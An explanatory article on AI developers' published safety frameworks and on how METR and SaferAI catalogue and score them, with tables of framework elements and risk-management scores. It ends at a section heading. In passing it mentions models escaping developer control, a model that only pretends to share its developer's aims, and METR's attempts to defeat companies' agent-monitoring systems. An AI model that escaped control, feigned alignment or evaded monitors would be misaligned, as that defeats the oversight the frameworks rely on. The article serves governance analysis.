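# Comparative analyses of AI developers' safety frameworks by evaluation organizations

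## Safety frameworks and the ways of comparing them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify and test for severe risks from its most capable models, and what it will do when a test finds one. Here, a developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Severe risks include a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks, or escaping its developer's control. Companies have published these documents since 2023 under many names, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A few outside organizations have since compared the documents to find out what each company commits to and whether those commitments are adequate.

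Most frameworks rely on what Anthropic (2026) calls an "if-then" commitment: if a model exceeds a stated level of capability, the company brings in stricter safeguards. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes this level, the capability threshold, as a proxy for risk. A company can measure what its model is able to do more easily than the chance that the model will contribute to an attack, and it presumes that beyond the threshold the risk is unacceptable without extra protection.

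OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical example. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a model that gives novices, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI commits to a defined standard of security controls for such a model, and to a defined standard of safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outside users. The "Critical" threshold covers models that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

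OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI itself judged both that Astra had reached the threshold and that the new safeguards were sufficient.

### Where the frameworks came from

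The idea came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and that in 2023 still used the name ARC Evals. METR had been consulting with several parties about it when Anthropic (2023) announced the first published framework on September 19 of that year. METR's own account, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), followed a week later. It listed five things a good policy should cover:

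- limits, meaning the observations about a model that would make further scaling unsafe;
- protections, meaning the current measures needed to contain catastrophic risks;
- evaluation, meaning the procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response, including whether the company is prepared to pause;
- accountability.

Under the last heading, METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a company was keeping its commitments, or at least notice if it wasn't.

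METR hoped these policies would appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Developers would commit to stop when tests found dangerous capabilities, which would address the concerns of people who expect catastrophe, but they could continue until then, which would suit people who think the worry is premature. This works only if the tests are accurate, which METR conceded was not assured. METR did not intend the policies to replace regulation, and it said so more explicitly in October 2023 after readers worried that it did. It expected several developers to adopt policies, third parties to then compare and criticize them, and the practices that survived to inform standards, audits and law.

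By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea used the AI Seoul Summit to extend the practice beyond these three companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

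The promise, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, is stricter about risk thresholds than about outside scrutiny. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and a definition at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached them. "In the extreme", they agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. On outside scrutiny, companies must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing whether the company adheres to its framework. Read literally, this allows a company to comply by explaining that nobody outside takes part.

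01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories in December 2025. Of the other eight, METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Pistillo notes that seventeen Chinese developers separately made similar voluntary commitments in 2024. The practice remains mostly voluntary, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

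### Who does the comparing

Five organizations account for most of the comparisons. METR and SaferAI are evaluation organizations, meaning groups outside the developers that test models or assess safety practices. SaferAI rates companies' risk management. The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy nonprofit, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is a government body, and the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body.

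The comparisons also differ in what they produce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's most detailed study, divides such comparisons into descriptive and evaluative work. METR, the UK institute and the Frontier Model Forum have described what the frameworks have in common without scoring them. SaferAI scores each framework against fixed criteria. The Future of Life Institute publishes grades from a panel of outside experts, who assess each company on evidence that goes well beyond its framework. Some researchers have proposed grading methods without applying them. Alaga and colleagues (2024), for example, drew up a rubric of seven criteria with grades from A to F.

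Some of the organizations that compare safety frameworks have ties to them. METR invented the type of document it catalogues, has written sample frameworks, and offers to help companies that are exploring one, though it states that indexing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. The Frontier Model Forum represents the industry whose documents it describes, and the UK government secured the Seoul commitments. These ties don't make their descriptions wrong, and anyone can check a catalogue against the published texts. They matter more for grades, which depend heavily on the choice of criteria.

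Each comparison also describes the frameworks only as they stood at one time. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. METR's December 2025 catalogue quotes version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version built on different principles. Anthropic now separates the plans it will pursue alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

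### Four questions about one promise

Suppose a framework says, "We will publish evaluation results for each major release." The sentence is invented, but the Seoul signatories made a similar promise to publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. A reader can ask what the company has promised, how good the promise is, whether it meets legal requirements, and whether the company keeps it. These questions are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

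A reader can learn what the company has promised from the document alone. A cataloguer finds the sentence, quotes it and records that the company commits to publication. This still takes some judgment, because if the company had written "we may publish" or "we aim to publish where appropriate", the cataloguer would have to decide whether that counted as a commitment. METR's catalogue is of this kind and tracks nine elements across the twelve frameworks.

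Judging whether the promise is good requires a standard from outside the document, and by most standards the promise has gaps. It doesn't define "major", and "results" could mean a single summary table or a full account of every test. It sets no deadline, so the company could publish six months after release, and it seems to exclude models that the company uses only internally. A grader who compares the promise with reporting in the nuclear industry will rate it lower than one who compares it with a rival that promises nothing, though both have read it correctly. Pistillo cites a useful test from the UK's technology department: a threshold should be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. "Major release" fails that test, and some real thresholds have failed it too. According to Pistillo, critics of OpenAI's first framework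 pointed out that people could reasonably differ over what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons.

Answering the legal question means comparing a framework with a statute or code, chiefly California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. The reader must establish whether the law covers the company and what it requires the company to publish. Compliance does not necessarily reflect quality, since a vague sentence may satisfy a lenient rule and an ambitious one may omit something the rule requires. The relevant text may also be outside the framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the California law and the European code, and Anthropic likewise leaves legal requirements that go beyond its policy to other documents. A reader who checked only the best-known framework of either company against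 the statute could easily report a gap that another document fills.

Reading the framework can't show whether the company keeps the promise. A checker would have to list the company's releases over some period, decide which were major, look for published results for each one, and compare the dates. Outsiders can do part of this. OpenAI, for instance, published its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model, which would count in its favor. It is harder to check whether the published results are complete. If a company ran a test, disliked the outcome and left it out, the public record would look the same as if it had never run the test. Finding out takes access to internal records or staff, so a compliance audit, an independent check on conduct, is a different job from comparing documents.

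Weak wording also makes promises hard to audit. If a company publishes nothing for a model and explains that the release was minor, the auditor has no definition of "minor" to dispute this with. Promises that depend on a capability threshold are even harder to audit, because the company itself may not know whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not say definitively whether they had passed it, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. An outsider relying on published test results is unlikely to be able to tell either.

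So any combination of the four answers is possible. For example, a company might comply fully with an undemanding framework, while the company with the strictest framework in the industry might miss a deadline in its first year. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI list as a limitation of their scores that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

### Why compare documents at all

Given those limits, the case for comparing frameworks has to rest on what the documents alone can do. Stelling and colleagues, building on work by Alaga and colleagues, give four reasons to compare them.

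Comparing frameworks can provide evidence that a safety measure is feasible. When one company commits to a measure, such as detailed public thresholds or outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to argue that the measure is impractical or premature, and they can borrow from the company's text. This is probably the most distinctive benefit of a comparison, since identifying who leads on a given point requires reading every company's framework. But a written commitment is limited evidence of feasibility, because it shows only that a company was willing to write it. The company's conduct will show whether it can carry out the commitment.

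The SaferAI researchers also argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, and that numerical scores let observers track whether a company improves or gets worse from one version of its framework to the next. But the easiest way to raise a framework's score is to edit the document. This can be useful, because a clearer promise is easier to hold a company to later, but a rising score might reflect little more than better drafting.

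Comparison can also produce precise suggestions. General advice to "be more transparent" leaves a company unsure where to start. A detailed assessment can quote the sentence that fell short, explain why, and propose a better one, as SaferAI does for every company on each of its 65 criteria. Of the four reasons, this one depends least on outside attention, because the suggestions are useful even if only the employee drafting the next version reads them.

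Finally, comparisons inform people who make decisions about these companies. Regulators can see where frameworks fall short of legal requirements and where the requirements need strengthening. Stelling and colleagues say comparisons can also help investors who want to assess their exposure, businesses that build products on a model and may inherit its risks, and civil society groups campaigning for rules. They also point out that a gap shared by every company may reflect underdeveloped technical methods. In that case tougher promises won't close it, and the finding is most useful to those deciding which safety research to fund.

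## METR's catalogue of common elements

METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies had promised frameworks there, but METR counted only three that had already published detailed ones: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It compared the three documents, identified eight shared themes, and quoted what the companies had written on each. Magic, a developer of coding models, also had a policy by then, which METR mentioned in a footnote.

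Companies agreed in the Seoul commitments to set thresholds and plan mitigations, but the commitments did not specify how to word either. METR presented its excerpts as filling out those broad objectives. A company that had not yet written its framework could look under the model security heading to see how three competitors had worded their provisions.

### Four editions

METR revised the document in November 2024, and its announcement of the revised version still describes three frameworks. It made bigger changes in March 2025, after the Paris deadline had passed and twelve frameworks were public. METR checked whether the nine new frameworks contained the components it had found in the first three, and published a table showing which companies had each element. It also renamed "covered threat models" to "capability thresholds", with nearly the same definition, and split the commitment to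 halt development and deployment into two elements, bringing the total to nine.

The table is biased toward Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because METR drew the elements from their frameworks. Those three were almost bound to have every element, and the table mainly measures how closely later frameworks resemble theirs. It has no row for a useful provision that appears only in a later framework. For example, Cohere, which sells models to businesses, promises to support customers who want to run their own tests before launching a product. The catalogue includes that promise only as one sentence among its quotations from Cohere on accountability.

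For the December 2025 edition, METR updated the quotations to include the second version of OpenAI's framework, the third version of Google DeepMind's, and the final version of the framework that xAI had first published as a draft. It also added matching passages from the European Union's Code of Practice and California's SB 53.

METR's list of updates, which runs to November 5, 2026, has no edition of the catalogue after the one from December 2025. Later entries include reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, evaluations of new models, and attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

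The catalogue quotes what the companies had written by late 2025, and some of the quotations are now out of date. METR's separate index of published policies, which dates from February 2025, lists five versions of Anthropic's policy that are newer than the one in the catalogue. The catalogue also includes OpenAI's statement that it had no model with Critical capabilities, which stopped being true when Astra reached that level in cybersecurity. The index is the better starting point for readers who want the current text.

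### How METR decides that an element is present

For each element, METR gives a name and a definition of a sentence or two, then quotes the passages in each framework that fit the definition. Only companies with a fitting passage appear in that element's row of the table. METR does not assign points or partial marks.

One element in METR's catalogue, conditions for halting deployment plans, is a commitment to stop deploying models if worrying capabilities emerge before adequate mitigations are ready. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, writes that it must restrict a model's deployment if it can't reach the necessary level of deployment mitigations, and must pause further development if it can't reach the necessary level of security. METR quotes this sentence under the elements for halting deployment and halting development, and credits G42 with both.

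OpenAI's mark for halting deployment rests on weaker language. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, but the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. xAI appears in the row because its release criterion requires a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test. The quoted text doesn't mention halting, but a company that followed the criterion would have to hold back a model that failed.

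METR counts all of these as present. It gives no rule for how firm a passage must be, so borderline cases depend on judgment, and METR's judgment has changed. Seven cells of the table changed between March and December 2025. Three of them were for xAI, which had replaced its draft. xAI gained marks for halting deployment and for accountability, and lost its mark for evaluation timing.

The other four belong to Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA, and METR's index lists no updates to their frameworks. The December edition quotes Meta and Cohere describing their documents as first versions. METR therefore seems to have read the same text differently, or to have found passages it had overlooked. For example, NVIDIA's new mark for halting development comes from a clause about mechanisms to pause development "when necessary".

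The revision changed only four of 108 cells, which suggests that most of the marks are stable. But three of the four concern Cohere and NVIDIA, which METR describes as emphasizing risks in particular domains rather than only catastrophic risk. Definitions taken from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit them worst, and the marks for Cohere and NVIDIA are the least certain.

### The nine elements in December 2025

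The counts below come from METR's two tables. The last column gives the companies that METR left out of each row in December.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
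| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | none |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 | none |

Most of the nine companies with capability thresholds define them in words. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science of assessing these risks is new. METR also counts xAI's numerical release criteria as thresholds, though that classification is open to dispute.

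Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. Someone who steals them can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't monitor requests or close an account, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. METR notes that deployment mitigations, the measures that keep users from misusing a model, work only while the developer has secure possession of the weights.

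Several companies base their security on the kind of thief they want to stop. Google DeepMind follows levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. DeepMind recommends level 2 for a model that gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. It recommends level 4 for a model that could automate the work of any team improving Google's AI, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level together.

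Other companies with the same mark promise less. For its most dangerous category, Meta will protect against theft as far as technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Cohere lists controls that many companies would have anyway, such as multifactor authentication and device monitoring.

Deployment mitigations include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its outputs and monitoring for abuse, and all twelve companies have some. METR separates halting deployment from halting development because the dangers differ. Users can misuse a deployed model, whereas a model still in training can be stolen, and some problems, such as a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, may be possible to detect and fix only during training. According to METR, six companies commit to both kinds of halt, five commit to one, and Cohere commits to neither.

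Elicitation is the rarest element. A test result shows only what a model did that time, which may be much less than it can do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will fail a test of biological knowledge even if it could answer the questions, and someone who later finds a way around the refusals will get the answers. To find out the most a model can do, developers have to take extra steps, such as training a copy not to refuse, training it further on the task, writing better prompts, giving it tools like a web browser, or building scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan and act over many steps.

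OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolding available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. Microsoft says its elicitation effort should reflect the resources of the attackers it has in mind. Amazon's quoted passage is much less detailed, a single sentence about "maximal capability evaluations" that will find the outer bounds of a model's abilities, but it gets the same mark. The five companies without this element may still do the work, but they haven't promised to, and a reassuring test result from them is harder to interpret.

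METR defines the timing element as concrete timelines for when and how often to test. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR quotes requires a comprehensive assessment when a model has four times the effective compute of the last model that was fully assessed, or when six months of improvements have accumulated. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as from more hardware.

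Some of the other companies in the row give no schedule. Meta says it evaluates an early version of the model and tests further if the results warrant it. G42 presumes its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. This saves a company behind the frontier from repeating expensive tests, provided the public benchmarks track the dangerous ability.

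Updating the framework is the easiest element to satisfy. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes, publishes each new version before it takes effect and logs the differences. Google DeepMind and Amazon promise to review theirs at least once a year. Naver says in one sentence that it will keep updating its framework as circumstances change.

### Counting by company

METR's table is arranged by element, so a reader has to check all nine rows to see how one company does. The next table is arranged by company and gives each one a total, calculated from METR's marks. METR doesn't publish these totals. The last column condenses METR's second table, which lists the threats each framework covers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

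| Developer | Elements in March 2025 | Elements in December 2025 | Threats covered in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 9 | CBRN; cyber operations; autonomous AI research |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 9 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment |
| G42 | 9 | 9 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity |
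| Microsoft | 9 | 9 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Meta | 8 | 9 | Chemical and biological risks; cybersecurity |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| Magic | 7 | 7 | Biological weapons; cyberoffense; AI research; autonomous replication |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
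| Naver | 5 | 5 | Misuse, such as biochemical weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | 3 | 5 | CBRN; cyber offense; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs, such as insecure code |

The twelve companies' frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements (nine per company), up from 84 in March. Six companies have all nine, and Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA account for thirteen of the nineteen missing elements.

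The totals are nearly useless for ranking the six leaders, because the marks don't distinguish between them and three of the six supplied the definitions. G42 covers two kinds of threat and Google DeepMind five, yet both have nine elements. The totals are more informative at the bottom, but they partly reflect how relevant the elements are to each company. Cohere wrote its framework around the risks to its business customers, and a company that doesn't expect to build a model capable of helping with weapons has less reason to say when it would stop building one. To judge whether to accept that reason, outsiders need to know how capable the company's models are, which they can't learn from the framework.

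In the threats column, eleven of the twelve companies list biological weapons or the wider CBRN group. All but Naver list cyberattacks, if Cohere's entry for malware counts. The other common threat METR names is automated AI research, which could speed up the development of more dangerous models, but only half the companies cover it. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation.

METR may list a threat as covered even if the developer has set no threshold for it. For example, Anthropic's cyber entry refers to a capability that the company said it would investigate. Anthropic had not specified what level of that capability would require stronger safeguards or what those safeguards would be.

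A company can narrow its framework without reducing the number of common elements METR counts in it. OpenAI had nine elements in both the March and December editions. In March, METR listed persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy and sustain itself) among the threats that OpenAI covered. In December, METR used the second version of OpenAI's framework, which dropped persuasion and moved the other two to a list of research categories. OpenAI studies these categories without the thresholds it sets for tracked risks.

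METR calls the catalogue "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says it is meant to give insight into current practice. METR also points out that nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable, and scoring adequacy would require settling that. It doesn't intend its index as an endorsement, and says it hopes that making the documents accessible will encourage dialogue, comparison and critique.

### Inside the accountability row

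METR defines accountability as the intention to set up both internal and external oversight so that a company carries out its framework properly. It marks all twelve companies as having this element. Of all the elements, accountability bears most directly on whether anyone checks that a company keeps its promises, and the quoted passages differ greatly on it.

Anthropic's accountability measures are the strongest. It commits to having a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously to a designated officer, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The policy limits the outside review to whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe. For instance, a reviewer could confirm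 that Anthropic wrote a required report on a model's capabilities without judging whether the report was right.

OpenAI tracks and investigates reported breaches, and it will bring in third parties to test models or safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants this and suitable testers are available. These testers would not assess whether OpenAI had followed its framework. If a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to tell the appropriate government authorities where that would help.

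Microsoft subjects its framework to internal audit and board oversight and protects employees who report concerns. G42 has a governance board that reviews its models for compliance, but all four members are its own executives and managers. G42 also promises an annual external review of whether its framework is adequate. Magic will report to its board every quarter on how far it has implemented its policy. Naver describes how risks pass from one internal committee to another.

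xAI assigns an owner to each risk. Most of its passage, however, concerns what it might do on learning of an imminent and significantly harmful event. It "may" notify law enforcement, revoke the accounts of those involved, shut a system down temporarily, and examine afterwards what went wrong. These would be sensible steps in an emergency, but they are optional, and they have little to do with whether xAI follows its own framework in ordinary times.

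METR's definition of accountability includes both internal and external mechanisms, but some of the passages it quotes describe only one kind. Naver's and NVIDIA's describe only internal mechanisms, and Google DeepMind's describes only external ones. The passages are excerpts, and METR warns that a company may cover parts of accountability in separate policies, so a provision missing from a passage is weak evidence that the company lacks one. Still, Anthropic's is the only one of the twelve passages that commits the company to an outside check of whether it did what it said it would, and the count of twelve does not show this difference.

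In its December 2025 summary, METR still credited "all three policies" with plans to look into oversight, for example by a board or an outside organization. The phrase refers to the three frameworks in the first edition, and METR kept it as the catalogue grew to twelve. The conclusion also slightly overstates what the table shows, saying that nearly every policy describes capability thresholds when a quarter of them don't.

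Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, took a different approach to OpenAI's framework, in which METR found all nine common elements. They examined what the text demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and compared the risks it covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a broad database of AI risks. They found that OpenAI asks for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encourages the deployment of models with "Medium" capabilities for causing severe harm, and allows its CEO to deploy more dangerous ones.

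The coverage finding is unsurprising, because OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms and the repository covers much more. The finding about the CEO is more serious, and METR's own excerpts support it, since they include the sentence that lets OpenAI's leadership accept residual risk. Both descriptions of the document are accurate, because OpenAI has written provisions on all nine elements but left itself room to depart from them.

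### Other catalogues, and who relies on them

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was an early list of this kind, published before most frameworks existed. It set out nine processes that a company's safety policy might include, so that outsiders could understand and compare the policies companies were publishing. None of the processes were mandatory.

A later catalogue from the UK AI Security Institute, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), collects current thinking from companies, governments and researchers on how to write a good framework. It arranges this material under risk identification and assessment, mitigation, and governance. Because it draws on more than the companies' own documents, it can include good ideas that no company has adopted, which METR's method rules out. However, readers learn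 less from it about what any particular company has promised.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* is closer to guidance than to description, since much of it concerns what frameworks "should" contain. It names five components, which the Forum calls a preliminary consensus among its member firms: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. The Forum says frameworks should define clear thresholds and analyze CBRN and cyber risks, but it reports no broad consensus on whether they should cover other threats, such as increasingly autonomous systems. METR's second table shows a similar division a year or so later.

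The Forum is more tentative on governance. It says frameworks "may" list commitments that ensure internal compliance and should specify oversight mechanisms "as appropriate". It leaves for future briefs how third parties might check whether a company adheres to its framework. It also states that all existing frameworks commit to restricting development or deployment when safeguards fall short. The Forum wrote that when only a handful of companies had published frameworks, and by METR's later marks Cohere is an exception.

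The Forum refers its readers to METR's catalogue for examples of each component in practice. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga and colleagues, cited the catalogue's first edition within weeks of its publication, when Alaga and colleagues knew of only one source that proposed criteria for judging frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI cite both the catalogue and the index, so METR's unscored work also served as background for a scored assessment.

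The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites METR's March 2025 edition when it observes that companies' frameworks share many similarities but differ in key respects. The December edition supports this observation equally well. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise lists elements that frameworks commonly include, but it adds that many frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world effects, which METR's marks can't show.

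The number of published frameworks shows that companies accept the practice of publishing one, but the quotations METR has gathered show much less agreement about what a company should then be bound to do. Some users draw more from the count than it can support. When twelve developers had published frameworks, for example, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that this demonstrated a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices.

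The age of the quotations will become a bigger problem the longer METR goes without a new edition. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on the field's technical foundations, cites the December 2025 edition with an access date of July 2026. By then the Anthropic policy that METR quotes had been out of date for five months.

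## SaferAI's scores against risk management criteria

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the same twelve frameworks that METR catalogued. It based its criteria on how industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking manage the risk of disaster, whereas METR drew its elements from the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on 65 criteria, published the results in December 2025 and revised them in 2026.

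### What the criteria measure

The criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in early 2025. Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray helped write the framework and also worked on the scores, so the standard is partly SaferAI's own.

SaferAI groups its criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, including previously unknown dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it would notice that the risk had exceeded that level. Risk treatment covers the company's safeguards and whether it keeps checking that they work. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can object to them and who audits the result.

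The second dimension relies on three terms. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. One of SaferAI's examples is a chance below 1% per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. Model tests can't measure this risk directly, so the company needs two kinds of measurable proxy. Key risk indicators show how high the risk is and are usually things the model can do, while key control indicators show how well the safeguards work.

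Suppose a company studies how criminals might use its model for cyberattacks. It concludes that the damage could exceed its tolerance once the model solves half the tasks in a hacking test, unless the safeguards block 99.9% of misuse attempts. Half the tasks is then the threshold for the risk indicator, and 99.9% is the threshold for the control indicator. Under SaferAI's criteria, if the model reaches the risk threshold and the company can't meet the control threshold, the company should pause until it can.

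Most published frameworks have the if-then part of this scheme but not the risk tolerance that would justify it. SaferAI argued in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about its 2024 ratings, that a company that sets a capability threshold has picked a tolerance whether it realizes it or not. In a typical disagreement described in the post, one person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because an attack could kill more than a million people, while another puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable. They disagree about how likely the attack is and how much risk is tolerable, and testing the model won't settle either point. SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent for using numbers. Early estimates of accident probabilities there were poor, but producing them forced experts to publish their methods, which critics and regulators then helped to improve.

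### How a passage becomes a percentage

Each criterion has seven possible scores. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't address it, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment with few details, 50% for adequate treatment with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for the highest possible standard. The scores are further apart in the middle of the scale because the researchers thought they could distinguish no mention from a brief one more reliably than they could distinguish two middling answers. Only one of the 780 scores is 100%, which Anthropic received for scheduling evaluations by both elapsed time and growth in effective compute.

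One researcher scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then checked the scores for consistency across companies and for sound reasoning, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained.

SaferAI then combines the scores using several layers of weights. Anthropic, for example, got 25% for internal audit and 75% for external audit, and since each counts for half, its audit score is 50%. Audit makes up a fifth of governance, which makes up a quarter of the total, so each audit criterion counts for 2.5% of a company's overall score. For a few criteria, SaferAI takes the higher of two scores instead of averaging them, so a company with strong outside verification of its security, for instance, doesn't lose points for saying less about its own proof.

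At least one set of subtotals in the published table is inconsistent with its component scores. Naver has 15% for key risk indicators, but it scored 10%, 0% and 0% on the three criteria that make up that figure, and no weighted average of those scores can reach 15%. The subtotals for Cohere and NVIDIA have the same problem. Key risk indicators make up about 5% of the total, so the discrepancy changes a company's total by roughly half a point at most.

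### The results

| Developer | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
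| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Each overall score is the mean of the four dimension scores. Anthropic's is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which SaferAI reports as 34%.

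The last row shows what SaferAI calls the peer ceiling, which is what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria. SaferAI combined the highest score on each criterion using the usual weights. The overall peer ceiling is (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 53.75, or 54%, which is three times the median.

The gap between the median and the ceiling is 55 points for governance but only 22 for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies' problem in governance is adopting known practices, since banks and airlines have long known how to run a risk committee or an internal audit. In risk analysis nobody scores well, perhaps because the methods for estimating risks from frontier AI don't exist yet. If so, a company could close most of the governance gap by borrowing text and appointing people, but it would need new research to improve much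 on risk analysis.

Some of the best provisions come from companies that aren't at the frontier. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta has the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Amazon is the most precise about how it will protect its model weights, and scores 74% for containment compared with Meta's 10%. NVIDIA scores highest for risk culture, partly because it promises regular safety drills. The leading developers might learn from these companies, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that a company far from any dangerous threshold can easily make ambitious promises because it doesn't expect to have to keep them soon. The peer ceiling counts such promises in full.

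### How much the ranking depends on the weights

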